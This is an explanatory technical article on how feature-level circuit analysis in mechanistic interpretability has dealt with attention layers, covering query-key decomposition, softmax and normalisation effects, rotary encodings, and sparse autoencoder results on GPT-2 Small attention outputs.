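# How feature-level circuit analysis handled attention before frozen attention patterns

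## What does an attention layer compute, and what must a feature circuit explain about it?

Feature-level circuit analysis is a method from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts people can understand. It explains how a language model arrives at its output in terms of features, which are directions in the model's activation space. Each feature is active on few inputs and usually has a readable meaning, such as "this token is a first name". A feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. The graph runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

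Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information at one position in the text, and an attention layer moves information between positions. To do this, an attention layer selects earlier positions and copies information from them. Attention has been harder than MLPs to fit into feature circuits because, although the copying is fairly easy to represent in a graph of features, the selection is not. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

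### One attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each layer reads the vector at each position and adds another vector to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries everything that one layer passes to another. Because layers only add to it, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An analyst can therefore study how a single term in this sum affects later layers.

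An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI on which much of this research ran, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, and three of them produce a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

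The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at the current position and the key at the other, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. (Most implementations also divide by a constant, which makes no difference to the argument.) The head computes a score for the current position and for every earlier one, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

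$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}.$$

These weights are the attention pattern. Three positions with scores of 3, 0 and 0, for instance, receive weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, and its fourth matrix maps the result back into the residual stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The output of the whole layer is the sum over its heads.

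Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices matter only through two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. With these the head reduces to two lines:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The first line is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is the output-value (OV) circuit, or value path, which determines what the head copies from the attended position and writes to the current one. The two circuits interact only through the attention pattern $A$.

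Elhage and colleagues often saw a flaw in one-layer models that shows how separate the two circuits are. Suppose a single head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head can't promote "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at", so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

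Once the attention pattern is fixed, the value path is linear, so doubling a vector at the source doubles its contribution at the destination. The QK circuit is nonlinear because each score multiplies two residual streams together and the softmax makes each weight depend on all the other scores.

In the first layer, queries and keys depend only on tokens and their positions. From the second layer on, they also contain what earlier heads have written, so an attention pattern can depend on a long chain of earlier computation. The standard example is induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. After A, B, and later A again, it predicts B. A previous-token head writes at the position of B that A came before it, and an induction head at the second A uses this information in the key to find B and copy it. The previous-token head affects only the key in this mechanism, not the content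 that is copied, and Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who overlooks this route will misunderstand what the head is for.

### From heads and neurons to features

Early circuit work used the architecture's own units, neurons and attention heads, as nodes. Many of these turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic, though this figure rests on their own reading of the ten features most closely tied to each head. A circuit made of polysemantic units can correctly describe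 one narrow task and still mislead about what those units do elsewhere.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, interpretable units exist but do not correspond to single neurons, so researchers have to search for them.

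In the autumn of 2023 two groups published the same search method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE): Bricken and colleagues, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few entries of a large dictionary. Apart from details of the bias terms, it computes

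$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k f_k\, d_k + b.$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, the vector $d_k$ is its direction, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero. Two quantities describe the outcome:

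- L0 is the average number of features active at once, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features and have an L0 of 20.
- The error term is what the dictionary fails to rebuild, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$.

In an early test of SAE features, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from sample texts and then predict, from the description alone, where else it would be active. By this measure, SAE features in the residual stream were on average far more interpretable than single dimensions or directions from standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the last layer. The group suspected that this was partly because the test did not account for a feature's effect on the output, which is often the best explanation of features in late layers.

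Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the MLP activations of a one-layer model. They remarked in passing that the same decomposition might work for the residual stream, attention head outputs, or queries and keys.

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. To join features into a circuit, one also needs to know how the features before an MLP layer produce those after it, and the neurons of that layer, with their non-linearity, stand in between. A transcoder gets round them. In the formulation of Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, it has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the input $x$ of the MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output $y$:

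$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f, \qquad \text{loss} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The transcoder can then replace the MLP layer. The effect of an earlier feature on a transcoder feature is the earlier feature's activation times a number that is the same for every prompt. This number is calculated by multiplying encoder and decoder weights. An analyst can therefore use an edge found on one text to learn something about other texts, which a local approximation through the original neurons would not allow.

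### What a closed circuit has to contain

In this kind of graph, each feature's activation is the ReLU of a weighted sum of its input activations. We call a circuit closed if other parts of the circuit explain every active feature and every edge weight between features. Tracing a closed circuit backwards ends only at the prompt's tokens and their positions.

Error terms keep a circuit open in an obvious way, since they feed into later features but have no readable meaning and no incoming edges. Attention patterns keep it open in a less obvious one. Take a feature $s$ at position $j$ that influences a feature $t$ at position $i$ through a single head. Its contribution is

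$$a_s \cdot A_{ij} \cdot \left( e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s \right),$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ its direction, and $e_t$ the direction to which the encoder of $t$ responds. The activation $a_s$ belongs to a node with incoming edges of its own. The product in brackets consists of trained weights and never changes. But the head computed $A_{ij}$ afresh for this prompt, out of queries and keys that other features helped to form, and nothing in the graph accounts for it.

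*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example in which this missing number is what needs explaining. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The feature graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the token "Sally" straight to the output "Sally". The edge correctly shows that the model attended to "Sally" and copied the name, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token rather than to "visiting" or "sad". If the first sentence had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, a head that copies names could have carried "Bob" forward just as well, and the attention weights would have determined which name it copied. The first "Aunt" presumably matters a great deal because it marks the following token as an aunt's name,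 but its influence runs through the key, and a graph of the value path omits that route.

### The indirect object task

Researchers have tried many of their methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both write a signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. At the last token of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and move this signal into the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" rather than to either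 "John", and copy the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The circuit did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. The largest difference they found was about as big as the preference that the circuit had kept in the first test.

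Most of this circuit serves to direct attention. A name mover's value path copies almost any name, and in more than 95% of trials the attended name was among the five tokens it favoured most. It would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the choice depends on the query, which the S-inhibition heads have altered. This is hard for a feature circuit to explain, because a graph of the value path would again show only that the model copied "Mary". Even the head-level account is incomplete on the query-key side, since Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns.

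### Frozen patterns before 2025

The simplest way to deal with $A_{ij}$ is to record it from one run of the model and treat it as a constant. This is called freezing the attention pattern. Attribution graphs made the idea familiar in 2025, but Elhage and colleagues had proposed it in 2021 as a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model, saves its patterns, and runs it again with the saved patterns in place. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the tokens in the prompt.

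In 2024, researchers using feature-level methods began freezing attention patterns, one prompt at a time. Kissane and colleagues froze the patterns and the layer normalisation, a rescaling that precedes each layer, to trace a feature in one attention layer back to features in earlier ones. Ge and colleagues described their graph as linear "under fixed attention scores". With those scores fixed, they first traced an output through the value path and the transcoders. They then returned to the heads that had mattered and split those heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

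Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs made freezing attention systematic by holding every attention pattern constant across a whole graph, for many prompts and on a commercial model. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, the original graphs came with no attempt to explain why the heads attended where they did.

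## Why do query-key scores resist reduction to a linear feature circuit?

In a linear feature circuit, an analyst can rank the contributions to a feature, drop the small ones and trace the large ones back towards the prompt. An attention score can't be divided among individual features in this way because it is a product of two residual streams, so its smallest parts belong to pairs of features. Even a complete breakdown of one score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other scores too.

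### Multiplying out a score

Suppose that a dictionary finds $m$ active features at the query position $i$ and $n$ at the key position $j$. The two residual streams are then

$$x_i = \sum_{p=1}^{m} a_p d_p + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{n} a'_r d'_r + b + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $b$ is the constant bias of the dictionary and the two $\varepsilon$ are error terms. Putting both sums into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

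$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,r} a_p a'_r \left(d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d'_r\right) + \sum_p a_p\, d_p^\top W_{QK} (b + \varepsilon_j) + \sum_r a'_r\, (b + \varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, d'_r + (b + \varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK} (b + \varepsilon_j).$$

The first sum has $mn$ terms, each pairing a query-side feature with a key-side feature. The next two sums have $2n + 2m$ terms in total, each pairing a feature with a bias or an error. The last product has four terms, none containing a feature, which brings the total to $(m+2)(n+2)$.

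In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) wrote down the feature-pair part of this sum for a small transformer they trained on the board game Othello. Ge and colleagues used the same expansion for GPT-2 Small. Kamath and colleagues call the breakdown QK attribution and also keep the bias and error terms, so their terms add up to the score.

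With 20 active features on each side, one head produces $22 \times 22 = 484$ terms for each pair of positions, and a layer with 12 heads produces 5,808. In a prompt of 100 tokens, where each token can attend to itself and to every earlier one, there are 5,050 pairs of positions, so a single layer has about 29.3 million terms. The value path has far fewer. With the patterns frozen, each source position contributes 22 terms per head to a given later feature, so following that feature at all 100 positions gives only about 1.3 million terms.

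These figures assume one dictionary for the whole residual stream. He et al. and Ge et al. instead trained a dictionary for each module that writes to it. In GPT-2 Small, 23 modules write to the stream before the last layer: the word embedding, 11 attention layers and 11 MLP layers. If each has 20 active features, a position has 460, and a single score has about 213,000 terms, even if we combine the errors at each position into one term.

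An analyst studying one head at one pair of positions can still work with a score that has many feature-pair terms, because many of them are tiny. Ge and colleagues were able to interpret an induction head in GPT-2 Small from the largest feature pairs. It is harder to represent such a pair in a graph where each edge runs from one feature to another.

### Dividing credit for a product

If a query feature of strength 2 and a key feature of strength 3 interact with weight 1, they contribute $2 \times 3 \times 1 = 6$ to the score. Removing either feature alone lowers the score by 6. The two effects therefore sum to 12, twice what the pair contributes.

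If a query feature added 2 to a score and a key feature added 3, removing them one at a time would lower the score by 2 and 3, which sum to the original 5. When the 2 and 3 are multiplied instead, neither feature contributes anything without the other, so any way of dividing the resulting 6 between them is a convention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two such conventions. One gives each factor half the credit, here 3 and 3. The other treats one factor as a constant and gives all the credit to the other.

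When we split credit for a product equally between two factors at each step, the result depends on how we group the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If we group the product as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If we group it as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one factor loses all 24 under either grouping. The example matters for attention because a head's output also has three factors, a query, a key and a value. The paper reports that in small attention networks trained without a softmax, multiplying the query and key first gives the same output as multiplying the key and value first, but different attributions.

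Gradients count the product twice as well. A common method, gradient times input, multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it and treats the result as that input's contribution. For the score, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x_i} = W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x_j} = W_{QK}^\top x_i.$$

Multiplying each by its own input and adding the results gives

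$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_j^\top W_{QK}^\top x_i = 2 s_{ij}.$$

This holds for any two residual streams and any weights. It also holds for features, because each feature pair appears once in the query-side total and once in the key-side total.

Halving the gradient-times-input values doesn't fix the double counting if only features get credit. Their sum counts each term between two features twice, each term between a feature and a bias or error once, and terms without features not at all. Suppose our feature pair contributes 6 and the query feature's interaction with the key-side bias adds 1. The true score is 7, but the features' gradient-times-input values sum to 13, half of which is 6.5.

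Researchers who attribute a model's output to its input tokens met this problem before anyone built feature circuits. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proves that a standard rule for passing credit backwards preserves the total when a layer adds two activations but not when it multiplies them. Its method rescales the credit to restore the total, which leaves open how much each factor deserves.

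*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derived the surplus for a whole attention head. Under the simplifying assumption that scores and inputs average to zero, gradient times input yields the correct total plus two copies of a term that measures how the scores vary together with the content at each position, one through the query and the other through the keys. The paper removed both copies by treating the attention pattern as a constant when computing the explanation. Freezing the pattern in a feature circuit is the same step, and it also leaves the query with no credit.

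Another option is to assign the 6 to the pair jointly instead of dividing it, as QK attribution does. The resulting list of pairs is exact, but a pair differs from an edge in a linear circuit. It connects two features, usually at different positions, to a number that in turn scales an edge between two other features.

### What the softmax does to a score

Suppose that our score of 6 has one rival, a position with a score of 4. The rival's score comes from a query bias, a constant part of the query that is present whatever features are active. The first position then receives a weight of

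$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^4} \approx 0.88.$$

If we remove the query feature, the first score falls to 0 while the rival score stays at 4, so the weight drops to $1/(1+e^4) \approx 0.018$. Removing the key feature instead has the same effect. Each removal lowers the weight by about 0.86, and the two reductions add up to about 1.73, even though an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

Suppose instead that the rival's 4 came from the same query feature interacting with a different feature in the rival's key. Removing the query feature would then reduce both scores to 0 and leave a weight of 0.5. The term of 6 is the same in both cases, but removing the query feature lowers the weight by 0.86 in the first and by only 0.38 in the second. Determining which case applies requires breaking down the rival's score too.

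The 0.5 in the second case can't be attributed to any feature, because two positions with scores of 0 share the attention equally. Arras and colleagues compare this to a bias in the softmax, which can produce a non-zero output when all its inputs are zero. Some of the weight therefore remains unassigned even after the analyst has accounted for every part of every score.

The softmax also disregards a great deal of what the scores contain. If we add a constant $c$ to every score in a row, the pattern stays the same:

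$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+c}} = \frac{e^c e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = A_{ij}.$$

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem that only differences between scores determine attention. A query feature that interacts with something common to every key could add 50 to each score without changing where the head attends. It would still come first in a list of score terms ordered by size.

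Differences between very low scores hardly matter either. If our example had a third position with a score of −20, raising that score to −10 would increase the position's weight by about one ten-millionth. Lowering the top score from 6 to 4, a change one fifth as large, would reduce the first position's weight from 0.88 to 0.5. Researchers use the term "attention-irrelevant variance" for the variation that the softmax suppresses. It is a problem for dictionaries as well as for attribution, because a dictionary trained to rebuild queries and keys accurately will use part of its capacity on differences that don't affect the attention pattern. To address this, later work trained dictionaries to reproduce the pattern itself.

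A single formula covers both effects. Let a feature contribute $c_k$ to the score at each position $k$. If we scale this contribution up slightly, the weight on position $j$ changes in proportion to

$$A_{ij} \Big( c_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\, c_k \Big).$$

A feature's contribution to $s_{ij}$ therefore matters only to the extent that it exceeds the feature's attention-weighted average contribution. A contribution that is equal at every position gives exactly zero, and contributions at positions with almost no attention barely affect the average. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and it gives small values when a weight is already close to 1, which is a problem for gradient methods.

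In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for this competition when they search for the earlier components that make a head attend to a particular position. To rank candidates, they average the formula along a path from zero scores to the actual scores. They then remove the candidates one by one, recomputing the full softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute for attention, and Franco and colleagues say this added spurious components to the circuits. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit shrank from 639 edges to 154 with the new version. The new version also defined its candidates more finely, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction comes from the softmax.

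Passing credit through the softmax can also make an explanation worse. You et al. compared two attribution methods on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. One method sent credit back through the softmax to queries and keys, and the other treated the attention weights as constants. The second agreed better with what happened when they removed parts of the input. Its advantage was concentrated in the middle and later layers, while in earlier layers sending credit back to queries and keys could help. The result suggests that a poor account of the attention pattern can be worse than none, though it is only indirect evidence about feature circuits because the test concerned input tokens.

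### Biases

The expansion above contains the bias of the dictionary. Many models, GPT-2 among them, also add biases of their own to queries and keys. With these the score has four parts:

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K.$$

The last two parts do not depend on $j$, so they add the same amount to the score at every position, and the softmax cancels them. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) used this argument in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* to prove that deleting the key bias from an attention layer does not change its output. An analyst should therefore delete such terms before ranking the rest.

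The query bias is different because $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ depends on the content of the key, so it makes the head favor some tokens regardless of the current token. Kamath and colleagues found such terms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a query-side bias interacts with features for names and makes certain heads tend to attend to names in general. Ge and colleagues describe a head in the second layer of GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, which they attribute mainly to a bias. These terms are easy to trace on the query side, since nothing in the prompt causes a trained constant. But they limit what an explanation can offer, because the features active at the current token don't contribute to that part of the score.

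### Normalisation

Most models normalise the residual stream before a layer computes queries and keys, dividing it by a measure of its size. The score is then no longer a product of two sums of features, because every feature at a position also affects the divisor for all the others.

If a position has two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4, its vector has length 5. Normalising the vector to length 1 changes the strengths to 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the second feature before normalising, the vector has length 3 and the first feature's normalised strength rises to 1. Its contribution to any attention score grows by two thirds, although its strength before normalisation is still 3.

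This dependence also disrupts the gradient calculation. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves its normalised form unchanged, so gradient times input, summed over everything at that position, is close to zero. Ali and colleagues proved that the total credit almost vanishes as it passes back through this step. The sum over both sides of a score is therefore twice the score if the analyst treats the divisor as a constant, and about zero if the gradient passes through it.

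In practice, analysts treat the normalisation divisor as a constant. Ali et al. freeze it, while He et al. and Kamath et al. replace normalisation with a linear approximation before they split the score. The score is then a product of two sums again, and its terms add up correctly for the prompt in question. However, the terms no longer predict exactly the effect of removing a feature, because the removal would have changed the divisor. Normalisation also complicates the cancellation of biases. A dictionary bias on the key side is the same vector at every position, but it contributes different amounts to the scores after being divided by a different number at each position.

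### Rotary position encodings

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, so a dictionary can learn features for position just as it learns features for content. Many newer models use rotary position encodings instead. These rotate each query and key by angles that grow with its position in the text, after the model has computed them from the residual stream. Write $R_{j-i}$ for the difference between the two rotations. The score becomes

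$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j.$$

The matrix between the two residual streams now depends on the distance between the positions. In each head, a pair of features therefore has a separate weight for each distance, up to 100 weights in a 100-token prompt. Suppose our query and key features lie in a single plane and point in the same direction, giving a score of 6 with no rotation between them. The score falls to 3 at a distance that corresponds to a 60-degree rotation, to 0 at 90 degrees, and to −6 at 180 degrees.

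A real head has many such planes that rotate at different speeds, and its score is a sum of cosine waves. The height and starting point of each wave depend on the content of the query and key. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to isolate a factor that belongs to position alone. A dictionary on the residual stream cannot supply that factor either, because the rotation happens later. Kamath and colleagues expect QK attribution to extend to rotary models, but they set position aside in their example of induction. They note that position should matter there. For instance, if a text names several aunts, the head that links a name to its title should pick the nearest title.

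Rotation also lets the key bias affect attention again. The term $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K$ varies with $j$, so the softmax no longer cancels it in general. This affects models with both biases and rotary encodings, such as the open Pythia family.

Franco and colleagues keep one fixed matrix per head by converting each bias into an equivalent vector added to the residual stream, and each rotation into an equivalent transformation of the residual stream. The original $W_{QK}$ then gives the correct scores. The conversion works only if the head's query and key matrices can be stably inverted on the space they use, which they verified for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. This saves a lot of work because one analysis of the matrix covers all distances. The transformed vectors still depend on position, so the same feature has a different direction at each position in the text.

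### Errors and recursion

In a linear circuit, an error term adds an unexplained amount to a later feature without changing the other contributions. In a query-key score, the error on one side multiplies every term on the other. With 20 active features on each side, 43 of the 484 terms contain at least one error, and in 40 of these the error multiplies a feature the analyst may understand well.

Suppose that on both the query and key sides, the features and bias account for 80% of what the head reads and the error accounts for the rest. If these shares multiply, the terms without an error explain $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the score. The share can be lower even when the SAE reconstructs the residual stream well. An SAE minimises its error over all directions, but a head reads only a few, so a small error can matter if it lies in one of them.

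Errors also affect the choice of dictionary. Kamath and colleagues considered methods that would have kept MLP computation linear, but errors built up across layers until they dominated the attributions, so they gave up that linearity and used residual-stream SAEs. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they identified "correct answer" features that draw attention to the right option. They could not work out how the model computed these features because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

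Even with a perfect dictionary, an analyst who has split a score into feature pairs still has more to explain. Each important pair has one feature at the query position and another at the key position, and the analyst has to trace both back to the prompt. In induction, for instance, the key feature comes from a previous-token head, whose own attention pattern also has to be explained. Ge and colleagues therefore alternate between tracing the value path and splitting scores for as long as necessary.

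The number of features to trace can grow quickly. If an analyst keeps five pairs for one score, there are up to ten features to trace. If a different earlier head supplied each of them, there are ten more scores to explain, with up to 100 features, and up to 1,000 one step further back. These are upper limits because many traces will lead to the same features, but the analyst must also decide which pairs to keep at each stage.

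In a linear circuit, one recovers the activation at the end by multiplying the edge weights along each path and adding up the paths. A query-key score instead multiplies the total from the query trace by the total from the key trace. Every path on one side therefore combines with every path on the other, so the two traces from a pair cannot be added to the graph as two more branches. The products also gain more factors with depth. If we ignore the softmax, normalisation and MLPs, the output of one attention layer contains products of a query input, a key input and a value input. A score in the second layer multiplies two such outputs, so it contains products of six embeddings. A score in the third layer contains products of eighteen. Gradient times input would count a product of six embeddings six times.

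### Holding one side fixed

Some of this difficulty disappears if one considers the two sides separately. Ge and colleagues describe the QK and OV circuits as "independent linear operators" on features, and for the QK circuit this is true in a limited sense. If we hold the key position fixed, $W_{QK}\, x_j$ is just a vector, and the score is an ordinary weighted sum of what is present at the query position:

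$$s_{ij} = \sum_p a_p \left( d_p^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \right) + (b + \varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

There are now 22 terms to read instead of 484. They add up to the score without double counting, and we can trace each query feature back like any other node. The same works for the keys if we hold the query fixed. Franco and colleagues do this, searching for components separately on the query side and the key side.

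Even the softmax becomes manageable if the analyst chooses a rival position $k$, because the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights is exactly the difference between their scores:

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = x_i^\top W_{QK} (x_j - x_k).$$

With both keys fixed, the difference between their scores is also linear in the query features, and anything that adds equally to both scores cancels. In our example the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the logarithm of their ratio is $6 - 4 = 2$. This difference may be all we need on the query side to explain, for example, why a head attended to "Mary" and not to "John".

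But a one-sided edge weight can change from one prompt to another, because $d_p^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ depends on the whole content of the key position. The two one-sided lists also can't be added together, since each already accounts for the entire score. Neither list shows which query features match which key features. The table shows two imaginary heads, each with query features $u_1$ and $u_2$ and key features $v_1$ and $v_2$, all of strength 1.

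| | Head with two specific matches | Head with general matching |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of $u_1$ with $v_1$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight of $u_1$ with $v_2$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight of $u_2$ with $v_1$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight of $u_2$ with $v_2$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| One-sided contribution of each feature | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 6 | 6 |
| Score without $u_1$ and $v_1$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Score without $u_1$ and $v_2$ | 0 | 1.5 |

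The one-sided contributions are identical, but removing a feature from each side affects the heads differently. Real heads can resemble the first column. Given a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that later repeats "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features in the query interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and that features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two matches were weak. A one-sided list would have shown that all these features mattered, but not that the head was making two separate comparisons.

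Franco and colleagues met the same limit when interpreting their one-sided results. A query-side direction does not specify what it matches, so they first used the head's weights to calculate the key direction that would respond to it most strongly. This identifies the kind of key that would best match the query, which may differ from what the key in a given prompt contains. Finding out what that key contains requires tracing its features as well, rather than treating it as a constant.

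## What do sparse autoencoders find in the outputs of attention layers?

An SAE trained on the outputs of an attention layer finds mostly readable features, which describe what the layer writes to the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues showed this between January and June 2024, first in a two-layer model and then in GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B. They also estimated which heads write each feature, and used the features to fill a gap in the explanation of indirect object identification.

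### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

An attention head forms a weighted sum of values, $z$, and then multiplies it by its output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, each head's $z$ has 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues joined the $z$ vectors of a layer's twelve heads end to end and trained their SAEs on the resulting vector of 768 numbers. They preferred this to training a separate SAE for each head because several heads may write a feature together.

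They stopped short of the output matrix for a practical reason. The matrix is linear, so they expected an SAE to find the same features on either side of it. But multiplying by the matrix also adds the heads together, and after that no part of a feature's direction belongs to any one head. Before the matrix, the first 64 entries of the direction belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. The direction $d_k$ of feature $k$ therefore splits into slices $d_{k,1}, \dots, d_{k,H}$, one for each of the $H$ heads, and the length of each slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

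$$\text{share of head } h = \frac{\|d_{k,h}\|}{\sum_{g=1}^{H} \|d_{k,g}\|}.$$

If a layer had three heads and a feature's slices had lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the heads' shares would be 57%, 43% and 0%. Kissane and colleagues call this weight-based head attribution, and it requires only the trained dictionary, not any text.

The share is a rough guide because the formula leaves out the output matrix, which may later stretch one head's slice and shrink another's. The share is also the same for every prompt, although a head's contribution to a feature varies with the text. To measure contributions on particular prompts, the group used direct feature attribution (DFA), which splits a feature's activation into parts from individual heads or source positions.

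### How good the dictionaries are

The group judged each SAE on three measures. One was L0. Another was the loss recovered, which compares the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, under three conditions: with the layer intact ($L$), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations ($L_{\text{SAE}}$), and with zeros in their place ($L_0^{\text{abl}}$):

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0^{\text{abl}} - L}.$$

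If the loss is 3.0 with the layer intact, 4.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 80%.

For the remaining measure, two members of the group inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They looked at the 20 examples that activated each feature most strongly and a sample that activated it more weakly, and counted the feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern throughout. The table gives the results, with layers numbered from 0.

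| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
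| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Two-layer model, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
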